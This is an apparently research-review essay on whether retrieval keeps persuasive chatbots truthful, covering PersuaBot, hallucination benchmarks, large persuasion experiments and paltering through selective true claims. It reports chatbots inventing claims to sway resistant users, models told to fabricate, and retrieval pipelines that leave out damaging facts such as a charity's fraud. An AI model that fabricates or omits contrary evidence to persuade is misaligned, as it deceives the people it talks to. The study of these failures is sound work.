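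*ConQRet* (Dhole, Shu and Agichtein, 2024) is a benchmark with longer arguments and more realistic sources. It uses 98 controversial topics from ProCon.org, a website with expert-written arguments for and against each position, and the 6,514 of the site's 7,177 cited web sources that the team could collect. A system has to find relevant documents and write an argument for one side. Language-model judges then separately assess the documents' relevance and the argument's grounding and quality. One version of the judge assesses relevance document by document, which helps show whether a weak argument comes from poor retrieval or poor writing. The team also inserted errors into arguments to test whether the judges would notice them.

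The retrieval test draws its irrelevant documents at random from other topics, which makes it easier in that respect than a real search. A system might only have to distinguish a page about vaccination from one about abortion, while a fundraiser's search engine has to distinguish a sound page about a charity from an outdated or misleading one.

Other researchers score facts separately within a broader assessment. In *R-Debater*, Li and Li (2025) tested a debating system on 32 held-out debates and rated its individual turns on subjective, logical and factual grounds. For whole debates, they scored the use of sources separately from argument and language, which makes it harder to miss weak evidence behind fluent language.

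### Facts that the persuader leaves out

ConQRet has an average of about 16 sources for each side of a topic, so it could be used to check what a one-sided argument omits. But its reference system ranks documents that support the assigned side higher, and the grounding score then measures how well the argument matches its evidence. An argument for or against vaccination could therefore get a full score without mentioning the strongest evidence on the other side.

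A short reply can also get a perfect score while leaving out relevant evidence. Suppose the persuadee asks where the Lantern Fund's money goes, and the fund's website includes an audit that found staff in one country had stolen part of last year's budget. The chatbot corrects the number of schools to nine, drops the claim about how long they stay open, and doesn't mention the theft. It scores 100% because all four of its claims are now grounded and accurate.

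Adding a sentence about the theft would make the reply much more honest, but the score would still be 100%, with five supported claims out of five. The rule Costello and colleagues use would discard the new sentence because it argues against donating. An omitted fact is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so a larger corpus or a stricter judge would not change the score.

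## Does retrieval reduce invented claims in persuasive conversation?

In the most direct test so far, adding retrieval to a persuasive chatbot cut its share of unsupported claims by about three quarters. Furumai and colleagues had 160 people discuss donating to Save the Children with one of four chatbots, all running on GPT-3.5. Checkers found no support on the charity's website for 23.9% of the plain model's claims, compared with 5.7% for PersuaBot, which uses retrieval. If both chatbots made about three claims per conversation and unsupported claims occurred independently, about 56% of the plain model's conversations would contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with about 16% of PersuaBot's.

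### How certain is PersuaBot's lead?

The conversations contained 465 claims in total. Furumai and colleagues don't report how many came from each chatbot, but an even split would give each one about 116. With n claims per chatbot, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For PersuaBot (0.943) and plain GPT-3.5 (0.761), this gives 0.088, or about nine percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for each rival.

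| Chatbot | Fact-checked rate | PersuaBot's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 94.3% | |
| WikiChat's method | 88.8% | 5.5 ± 7 |
| RAP, prompted version | 79.9% | 14 ± 8 |
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 76.1% | 18 ± 9 |

PersuaBot's lead over WikiChat's method, which deletes unsupported claims without replacing them, could therefore be due to chance. Its lead over the plain model is much less likely to be due to chance. The formula treats every claim as independent, although a chatbot that invents one claim in a conversation may well invent another. But even if the claims in each conversation were either all supported or all unsupported, leaving only 40 independent observations per chatbot, the lead over the plain model would be about 18 ± 15 points.

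RAP also retrieves text, but it scored only 4 ± 11 points above the plain model. Retrieving unchecked answers from earlier persuaders may do little to reduce unsupported claims.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to the plain model, because PersuaBot and WikiChat's method searched the same website that the checkers used as evidence. If GPT-3.5 made a true claim about the charity that the website didn't mention, the checkers would have counted it as unsupported. Some of the plain model's 23.9% may therefore be accurate, and retrieval probably reduced invented claims by less than the difference between the figures.

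### Persuadees who resist

A persuader has the most reason to invent claims when true ones fail to persuade. Furumai and colleagues explored this with simulated users. Each task had 20 "soft" users, who were open to persuasion, and 20 "tough" users, who were unfriendly or sceptical. The table shows the percentage of claims that checkers found to be supported. The two base models, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Llama 3, date from 2023 and 2024.

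| Task and users | PersuaBot, GPT-3.5 | WikiChat's method, GPT-3.5 | Plain GPT-3.5 | PersuaBot, Llama 3 | WikiChat's method, Llama 3 | Plain Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, soft | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.2 | 93.0 | 85.0 | 72.4 |
| Donations, tough | 91.0 | 83.3 | 64.4 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 89.2 |
| Travel, soft | 97.2 | 87.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 87.9 |
| Travel, tough | 96.6 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 90.0 | 66.8 | 80.5 |
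| Health, soft | 96.7 | 94.6 | 80.2 | 97.5 | 93.5 | 89.8 |
| Health, tough | 96.6 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 95.9 | 76.7 | 85.1 |

When GPT-3.5 asked for donations, unsupported claims were clearly more common with resistant users. The share of supported claims fell from 79.2% with soft users to 64.4% with tough ones for the plain model, from 100% to 91.0% for PersuaBot, and from 81.5% to 66.7% for RAP, which could only do the donation task.

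Furumai and colleagues suggest that chatbots try to win over reluctant users with facts that suit their preferences. In one conversation, a user said they would rather spend their money on themselves. PersuaBot replied that giving through an IRA, a US retirement account, can be tax-free. The charity's website may well support this, but US law allows tax-free gifts from an IRA only for people aged 70½ or over, so PersuaBot may have offered the user a benefit they couldn't claim. Tailoring an argument to a reluctant user can take a chatbot into specialist subjects like tax, where mistakes are easier to make.

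Including RAP, the rate with tough users was lower than with soft users in 13 of 20 pairs, higher in six and equal in one. Plain GPT-3.5 did slightly better with tough users on travel and health. With Llama 3, all four chatbots did better with tough users on donations. Resistance therefore seems to increase invented claims in some settings, depending on the model and the task.

For all four chatbots, the rates from conversations with people fall between the rates from the soft and tough simulated users. This is some evidence that the simulated users weren't wildly unrealistic, at least for donations with GPT-3.5.

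### When retrieval makes things worse

With Llama 3 and tough users, WikiChat's method did worse than no retrieval on two tasks. Its fact-checked rate was 66.8% for travel, compared with 80.5% for the plain model, and 76.7% for health, compared with 85.1%.

According to Furumai and colleagues, this happens because the model has few facts left but is still instructed to persuade, so it fills the gap with new, unsupported claims.

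The evidence for backfiring is only suggestive. The Llama 3 conversations contained 1,985 claims, or about 99 for each chatbot with each set of users. With samples of that size, the plain model led by about 14 ± 12 points for travel and 8 ± 11 for health. Across the whole table, WikiChat's method beat the plain model in nine of the twelve comparisons, so deletion usually helped.

PersuaBot beat the plain model in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 17 points with GPT-3.5 and 9 with Llama 3. The gain may be smaller with Llama 3 because that model said less. Across 400 conversations, the chatbots made about five claims per conversation with Llama 3 and about nine with GPT-3.5. Furumai and colleagues note that Llama 3's less informative replies gave it fewer chances to invent something, even without retrieval.

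The paper overstates one result. Furumai and colleagues write that PersuaBot had the highest rate in every experiment, but their table shows WikiChat's method ahead in two Llama 3 comparisons, by 96.7% to 94.8% for donations with tough users and by 90.9% to 90.0% for travel with soft users. Both gaps are well within the margin of error. Despite its high rate on donations with tough users, WikiChat's method scored only 2.2 out of 5 for persuasiveness and 2.0 for relevance there.

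### Evidence from chatbots that don't persuade

Before PersuaBot existed, researchers had shown that retrieval reduces false statements in ordinary conversation. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) trained versions of BART, the small language model in the original RAP, on the *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations. Researchers in their lab judged 100 replies from each version on topics that the training conversations hadn't covered. Without retrieval, 68.2% of the replies contained something false, compared with 7.9% with the best retrieval method.

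In one conversation about Elvis Presley's songs, the version without retrieval named "Love Me Do", a Beatles song, and dated it to 1999. The best version with retrieval named "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly dated it to 1956. Its reply also included "I really like" the song, a claim of personal taste that Wikipedia could not support.

Retrieving more text did not always help. When Shuster and colleagues gave the best version 25 passages instead of five, its rate of false replies rose from 7.9% to 19.8%. Another version's rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%. Retrieval may also have made the replies slightly duller, which would be a real drawback in a persuasive system. Judges found 85.5% of replies engaging without retrieval and 78.0% with the best method, though 100 replies are too few to rule out chance. Shuster and colleagues attribute such drops to models sticking too closely to the retrieved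 text.

Far larger models still make unsupported claims when they search, at least on hard questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A language model playing the user then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model had instructions to cite sources for its facts.

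For the first three subjects, an automatic judge extracted claims from the replies, opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and searched for more evidence if needed. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, it counted a whole reply as a hallucination if any command, package or function was made up. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with people 88% of the time about whether a source supported the claim. The table shows the hallucination rates, in percent, for the two models that the team tested both with and without web search.

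| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate of invented claims for Opus and lowered it by less than a third for GPT-5.2. In two cases the rate rose slightly, but both rises are small enough to be due to chance, so they suggest only that search didn't help there.

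Search was much better at preventing made-up sources than made-up details. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper on the SimpleQA test but said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A persuasive system could make the same mistake by citing a charity's real annual report for a figure that isn't in it.

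Part of the problem was that the models couldn't open PDFs from their search results, and many research papers are mainly available in that format. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which probably explains some of the difference between the two models.

The conversations also became less reliable as they went on, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, apparently because the model was building on its own mistakes. These conversations had only three turns, while the people who talked to PersuaBot had to send eleven replies.

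These rates don't predict how often a fundraising chatbot would hallucinate, because Fan and colleagues chose questions that needed obscure details. Other tests had more favourable results. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% of a set of search tasks right, GPT-5 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 73.2%. On a separate set of factual questions, without search, the three models scored 76.4%, 55.8% and 30.6%. The article attributes the gap to searching, but it could also reflect differences in difficulty between the two sets.

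### The same questions with and without search

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters et al., October 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving GPT-5.6 Luna and the six open-weight configurations identical search results about recently changed facts. The results always included the page with the right answer, so any errors came from how the models used the results.

Each model judged whether statements were accurate, with and without search. Search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. On open questions, such as which club a footballer plays for, accuracy with search ranged from 85.8% for Qwen3-8b to 95.4% for gpt-oss-20b. Without search, Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly (23.3%). It scored 91.8% with fixed search results and 93.5% with its own search tool.

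These accuracy figures exclude cases where a model declined to answer. Most of the prompts also required a fixed final line, with "cannot verify" as an option. Walters and colleagues tested that line on Luna and found that it reduced false endorsements by 17.5 points. A persuasive chatbot writes free prose and is rarely told it can say that it can't verify something, so it might do worse with the same evidence.

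The models also differed in how often they opened a page. The model gpt-oss-120b answered from the short extracts in the search results in only 2.6% of its searches, compared with 64.6% for gemma-4-31b. Both got about 92% of the open questions right, so extracts are often enough. Relying on them was riskier for sports, where the open-weight models gave outdated answers 20.2% of the time after reading only extracts, but 2.1% when they cited a page they had opened.

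Supplying the relevant page directly helped most. gpt-oss-20b endorsed 11 of 47 outdated sports claims when it had search results to choose from, but only one of 50 when the relevant page was already in its prompt. Repeating the question after each opened page helped less, correcting 41 of 157 failures in another test where models had to find one outdated statement in a list of true ones. PersuaBot already places retrieved facts in its final prompt, which should protect it from some of these errors. A chatbot that browses the web itself would be more exposed to them.

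### Why errors survive a search

The errors that remain have several causes, and each calls for a different fix.

| What goes wrong | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds nothing relevant | PersuaBot suggests hot springs to someone who wants to stay at home | Dropping the point, or adding pages to the corpus |
| The model finds the evidence but doesn't use it | A model names a footballer's old club although a result gives the new one | Putting the page in the prompt |
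| The model fills a gap with an invented claim | WikiChat's method adds unsupported claims for tough users | Finding a true claim to do the same job |
| The source is out of date | A chatbot calls Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco | Updating the corpus and dating the claims |

In one conversation, a simulated user who disliked travel asked PersuaBot for familiar things to do at home. PersuaBot's corpus was the website of Japan's national tourism organization, which contained little that suited this user. PersuaBot suggested hot springs and a stay in the countryside, then repeated its earlier ideas of virtual tours and Japanese cooking. A checker could have found support for all of this, even though much of it didn't answer the request.

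Shuster and colleagues' best retrieval version generated the claim that Thierry Henry was managing the football club Monaco. The claim was grounded in their copy of Wikipedia, which was made while he held the job, but he had left by the time they wrote their paper.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A developer might tell a model to trust the retrieved page so that it doesn't ignore good evidence, but Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar instruction led to more wrong answers when the document was outdated. This approach is therefore safe only if someone keeps the corpus up to date.

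Gap filling is the problem most closely tied to persuasion, so a low error rate on factual questions is weak evidence that a model will stay accurate when it asks for money.

### No repeat on a 2026 model

Nobody appears to have repeated PersuaBot's comparison using a 2026 model. Chen and colleagues reran the donation task with two recent models but did not report checking the persuader's claims.

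*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, but it doesn't compare a persuader with retrieval to the same persuader without it. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 cited concrete facts about what donations achieve when asking people to give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Software checked the claims in all the team's experiments, and accuracy varied widely between models.

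Such a comparison might now show a much smaller benefit from retrieval. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra argued for policies in conversations with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. The paper describes no search tool, yet an automatic check against the web rated 95.7% of the model's 12,681 claims as accurate. If a model is already that accurate, retrieval can add at most 4.3 points, whereas PersuaBot's fact-checked rate was 18 points higher than GPT-3.5's.

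But newspapers and official reports cover British policy in detail, while many charities get far less attention. In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were fairly likely to admit ignorance about artworks and papers that didn't exist, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. Small local charities are also real but obscure, so retrieval could still prevent many invented claims about them.

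## Do facts make a chatbot more persuasive, and does accuracy suffer?

Besides reducing invented claims, retrieval may help a persuader by finding facts that could themselves change minds. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of that idea. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The team counts 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 different people took part because some joined more than one experiment.

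Each chatbot argued for one position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

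### Eight ways to argue

The team randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With the information prompt, the model had to lead with evidence the person was unlikely to know, cite specific studies and experts, and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Other prompts had it use personal stories, signs that similar people agreed, or "moral reframing", which links a policy to values the listener already holds. Another used "deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the person's views at length before it argues.

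The information prompt worked best. It moved opinions by 10.60 points on average, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which gave the model no particular strategy. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing (which instructs the model to listen first) did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

Asking the model for facts added about 2.3 points, a large gain compared with those from other changes. Giving it personal details, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, added 0.43 points. A tenfold increase in training computation, which takes far more resources than asking for facts, was associated with a gain of 1.59 points.

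### Does each extra claim change minds?

Hackenburg and colleagues call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the eight prompts they compared, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. Because the team assigned the prompts at random, we can be fairly sure that the information prompt persuades better than the basic one. But the information prompt also asked for an authoritative tone, helpful analogies and answers to common misconceptions, and any of these could have changed people's minds instead of the extra claims. The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, but it is based on only eight prompts, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of claims at random and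 keep the rest of the prompt the same.

The number of claims doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In another part of the study, the team trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The rest presumably came from other qualities of the chosen replies, such as more relevant facts or better wording.

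Information density predicts persuasion well for such a crude measure. The team estimated the average number of claims for every combination of model, prompt and training method, then tested how well that number predicted people's final opinions. It explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the combinations, and 75% among models their developers had already trained for chat. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot, not why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

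### What happened to accuracy

An automatic check against the web rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the most persuasive models became much less accurate when the team told them to use information. The table shows the percentage of claims rated accurate.

| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 62 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56 | 70 |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72 | 82 |

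These percentages understate the change for the persuadee, because the information prompt also produced far more claims. GPT-4o of March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Using 25 and 10 as round figures gives

$$25 \times 0.38 = 9.5 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 0.22 = 2.2$$

So a person would hear about 9 or 10 inaccurate claims in a conversation instead of about 2. These counts are approximate because the team averaged accuracy by conversation rather than by claim. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 8 to about 15. Because both increased, we can't tell from the totals alone which kind persuaded the people who changed their minds.

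The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with its position. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all the conditions. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

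More capable models were not reliably more accurate. Among the open models that the team trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. But more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, and the share was about 13 percentage points lower for the much older GPT-3.5. Differences in how companies train their models after the initial stage seem to matter more here than size.

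### Do the false claims do any of the work?

Removing false claims would make a chatbot less persuasive if people find them more convincing than true ones. But if false claims are only a by-product of making many claims, a developer could replace them with accurate ones and lose little persuasiveness. The table shows how four changes the team made affected persuasion (in points) and the share of accurate claims (in percentage points).

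| Change | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on successful conversations (Llama) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Using GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Adding an instruction to fabricate (Llama, 405 billion parameters) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in persuasion varied in these results. The newer GPT-4o gained about one and a half times as much persuasion as the models with the reward model, but lost more than five times as much accuracy. Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

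The most direct test was instructing the model to fabricate, and the result favours the by-product explanation. The model's claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. The 95% interval for the change in persuasion, calculated from the published p-value, runs from a loss of about 1.7 points to a gain of about 0.3.

However, accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points, which means half an extra inaccurate claim in a conversation with 20 claims. If each false claim added 0.60 points, twice the average for all claims, swapping half a claim would add only 0.15 points, which the experiment could easily have missed. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying", which is a stronger claim than the fabrication test alone can support.

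The team also compared all the randomized conditions in each experiment. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. This comparison covers a much wider range of accuracy than the fabrication test, but the conditions also differed in other ways, so the result is only an association.

The evidence suggests that grounding could in principle remove many of the errors and keep most of the persuasive effect, but this depends on how the errors are removed. If the 0.30-point slope is causal, a checker that deleted nine or ten inaccurate claims from a conversation with GPT-4o would reduce the effect by nearly three points, which is more than the information prompt's average advantage over the basic one. Replacing each failed claim with a true one, as PersuaBot does, would then make more sense than deleting it.

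Hackenburg and colleagues did not build their chatbots around a vetted corpus, so they did not test this. A chatbot that has to support every claim might use weaker evidence or run out of it. That risk is greatest when few facts support the persuader's side, as with the conspiracy theories in the truth-constraint experiment by Costello and colleagues.

### The same prompt on a newer model

The loss of accuracy may partly be a problem with 2025 models. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same information prompt, word for word, and checked its claims with the same method. In their control group, which saw no label or warning about the chatbot, Terra made about eight claims per conversation, and 96.3% were accurate. If the errors were spread evenly, roughly one conversation in three contained an inaccurate claim. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points.

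This shows that a chatbot doesn't need many inaccurate claims to be persuasive. The 12.6 points aren't directly comparable with the 10.6 that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because the newer study reports the change from before to after the conversation without subtracting the change in a group that had no persuasive conversation. Most of its 60 issues were also among those on which people had changed their minds most in the earlier study.

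In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, Terra made 2.0 claims per message, nearly three times the earlier study's average of 0.7. They suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss in accuracy. That is plausible, but the earlier average includes small models and prompts that did not ask for facts. With the information prompt, GPT-4o of March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation, or about 3.5 per message if those conversations were of average length. Terra may have been more accurate partly because it made fewer claims, and their experiment does not show how accurate it would be at 25 claims per conversation.

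### Taking the facts away

Researchers can also test what facts contribute by forbidding the chatbot to use them. The best examples come from research on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,044 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

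*Just the facts* describes a follow-up with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation. The chatbot still reduced belief when people knew it was trying to change their minds, when they treated the conversation as a debate, and when its replies were short. It also reduced belief when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version with no detectable effect was the one in which GPT-4 was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

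The experiment is much better evidence for the role of facts than a correlation with the number of claims, but it has two limits. With eight versions, each group had only about 160 people if the groups were equal, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Also, a chatbot that can't use evidence can't respond properly to what the person has said. If someone believes the moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave, a chatbot without facts can't explain the flag, so its reply is less relevant as well as less informative. The experiment therefore shows that the combination of information and relevance matters, which may be enough for a persuader deciding whether to retrieve evidence.

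In an experiment with 955 people, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that talking to a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when participants thought they were talking to a human. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on people trusting a machine more than a person.

Experiments on political persuasion found a similar but less absolute result. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the conversations moved support by around two to three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality. The team also ran experiments around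 elections in Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, the chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

Without facts, chatbots were still somewhat persuasive in the political experiments but had no detectable effect on belief in conspiracy theories. This may be because people usually support a conspiracy theory with particular pieces of evidence, which a chatbot can answer. A preference between candidates also depends on values and loyalties, which a polite conversation could affect without statistics.

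Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model. Instructing chatbots to be factual therefore does not make them equally accurate for both sides. A vetted corpus might help if it contains equally good material about both candidates.

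### What stories and sympathy add

In these experiments, social and emotional content added less to persuasion than facts did. Lin and colleagues examined 27 strategies their chatbots used, and factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. Emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the information prompt was more persuasive than storytelling, moral reframing and every other alternative. *Just the facts* found that only strategies based on reasoning helped explain why people changed their minds, and people who felt persuaded mostly credited the chatbot's rational, evidence-based approach.

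Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results apply only to these strategies as language models carry them out, so the results don't show that emotional persuasion fails in general. They add that people may see a chatbot as less empathic than a person. The storytelling prompt also asked for personal experiences, which a model would have to invent.

Models may also be less practised at emotional appeals. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations between five models and people seeking information or advice, without asking the models to persuade, and compared the replies with popular Reddit comments. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies but only 22.6% of the human ones, while people more often used fear, guilt and other negative emotions, or told stories about ordinary people's experiences. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five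 models, labelled the strategies, so the exact percentages depend on how it classified them. The study measured how often models use each strategy, not how well it works, but the results suggest that an information prompt tells a model to do more of what it already does.

The subject of the conversation changes this mix. In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of the models' replies, compared with 19.6% overall, and compliments and positive emotional appeals were also more common. Someone afraid of an injection might likewise need reassurance before a statistic helps, but the political experiments can't show whether that is true.

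Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. A fact can show that a charity spends its money well, but a person may already believe this and still not give. An appeal that makes the cause feel urgent could matter more in that case. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that uses only facts, only emotional appeals, both, or neither, then count actual donations. Comparing one prompt with another would not show whether emotional appeals make facts more effective, because the information prompt explicitly steers the model away from such appeals.

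### Is a conversation better than a page of facts?

An organization with vetted facts could also publish them without a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their chatbots with a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation added 2.94 points. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.60. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

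Conversation may be more persuasive at least partly because it has room for more facts. A chatbot that sends seven messages can easily say more than 200 words, and it can address whatever the person asks about. A fairer test of conversation itself would compare it with a text that makes the same number of claims. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues say their own result contrasts sharply with such smaller studies, but they compared conversation only with short messages.

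*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports another experiment, with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. Some had a five-turn conversation with a chatbot that challenged their conspiracy theory about it, while others read a static fact sheet or chatted about something unrelated. Belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower after the challenging conversation than in the other two groups combined. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 65% of the people whose theory was challenged ended up below the average of the others. The advantage over the fact sheet alone could be larger or smaller.

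These results are a poor guide for vaccination. A health agency's leaflet is usually carefully tested and can be much longer than 200 words, so it is a stronger competitor than the short messages in the political experiments. The agency's name on it may also persuade people in a way that a chatbot's replies do not. If most worries about a vaccine are common ones, a good leaflet can answer them in advance. A chatbot has a clearer advantage with unusual questions, if its corpus contains the answers.

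Both formats also depend on people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they caution that in ordinary life people may not choose to have long, information-heavy conversations about politics. A parent with one question about a vaccine may leave after the first reply, before the chatbot can make 25 claims.

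## Can a system mislead when every claim it makes is true?

A chatbot that never made a false or ungrounded claim could still mislead people by choosing which true claims to make. Researchers call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial assistant that says, "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns," and leaves out the fund's high risks.

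People who palter, or mislead with true statements, usually do so on purpose. A retrieval system can mislead in the same way without anyone intending it, because every step between the corpus and the reply leaves out some facts.

### How PersuaBot answered a worried donor

When the donor had heard of donations being misused, PersuaBot replied that 85% of the charity's spending went to programmes, that the charity was committed to transparency, and that its accounts were independently audited. This reply shows how claims are selected at each step. Furumai and colleagues present the exchange as a success.

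Every claim in that reply may be true, and nothing in the study suggests that the charity had misused money. But PersuaBot has no step that looks for contrary evidence, so it would probably have given the same reply even if the charity had misused money.

Because PersuaBot searched only the charity's website, the choice of corpus largely determined what it could tell users. If a regulator or a newspaper had criticized the charity, PersuaBot would most likely have missed the criticism.

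PersuaBot narrows the search further by basing the query on its own draft. If the draft praises the charity's finances, PersuaBot searches for more good news about them. Furumai and colleagues compare the query to a question a user might ask if they wanted "information that may help convince them". A user trying to find out whether the charity was honest would ask a different question.

The search program ranks pages by how closely they match the wording of the query. Suppose a charity's website has one page about its efficient use of donations and another about a fraud in one of its offices. A query about using donations efficiently will match the first page more closely. Because only the best matches reach the model, a search program that works perfectly can still leave out the fraud page, which the donor most needs.

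Finally, the model chooses among the facts that are left, as a worked example in PersuaBot's last prompt shows. A user says they don't know how their money will help people. The list of facts relevant to this concern is empty, but the list for the strategy "tell an impact story" describes Amber, a young mother in West Virginia whose family gets help from an early education programme. The example reply tells Amber's story and doesn't explain how the charity spends its money. The prompt also includes an instruction to say something like "I'm not sure" when the model lacks the facts to answer a question, but the example reply contains no such admission.

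### Three favourable findings out of ten

A small calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a charity is equally likely to be good or poor, and researchers have published ten findings about it. Each finding is favourable with a probability of 0.7 if the charity is good and 0.4 if it is poor. A chatbot reads all ten and shows a donor three favourable ones.

A trusting donor treats these as three ordinary findings that happened to be favourable. The chance that the charity is good then seems to be

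$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.4^3}=\frac{0.343}{0.407}\approx 0.84$$

Another donor knows that the chatbot shows three favourable findings whenever they exist. For this donor, the three findings reveal only that at least three of the ten were favourable. That is true of 99.8% of good charities, but also of 83.3% of poor ones, so the chance that the charity is good is

$$\frac{0.998}{0.998+0.833}\approx 0.55$$

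After hearing the same true statements, the informed donor should raise the estimated chance that the charity is good from 50% to only 55%, but the trusting donor raises it to 84%. A typical poor charity has four favourable findings and six unfavourable ones, and a donor who saw all ten would put the chance that it was good at 13%.

The three findings are worth less when the chatbot has more to choose from.

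| Findings available to the chatbot | Chance that the charity is good, given three favourable ones |
|---|---|
| 3 | 84% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 50% |

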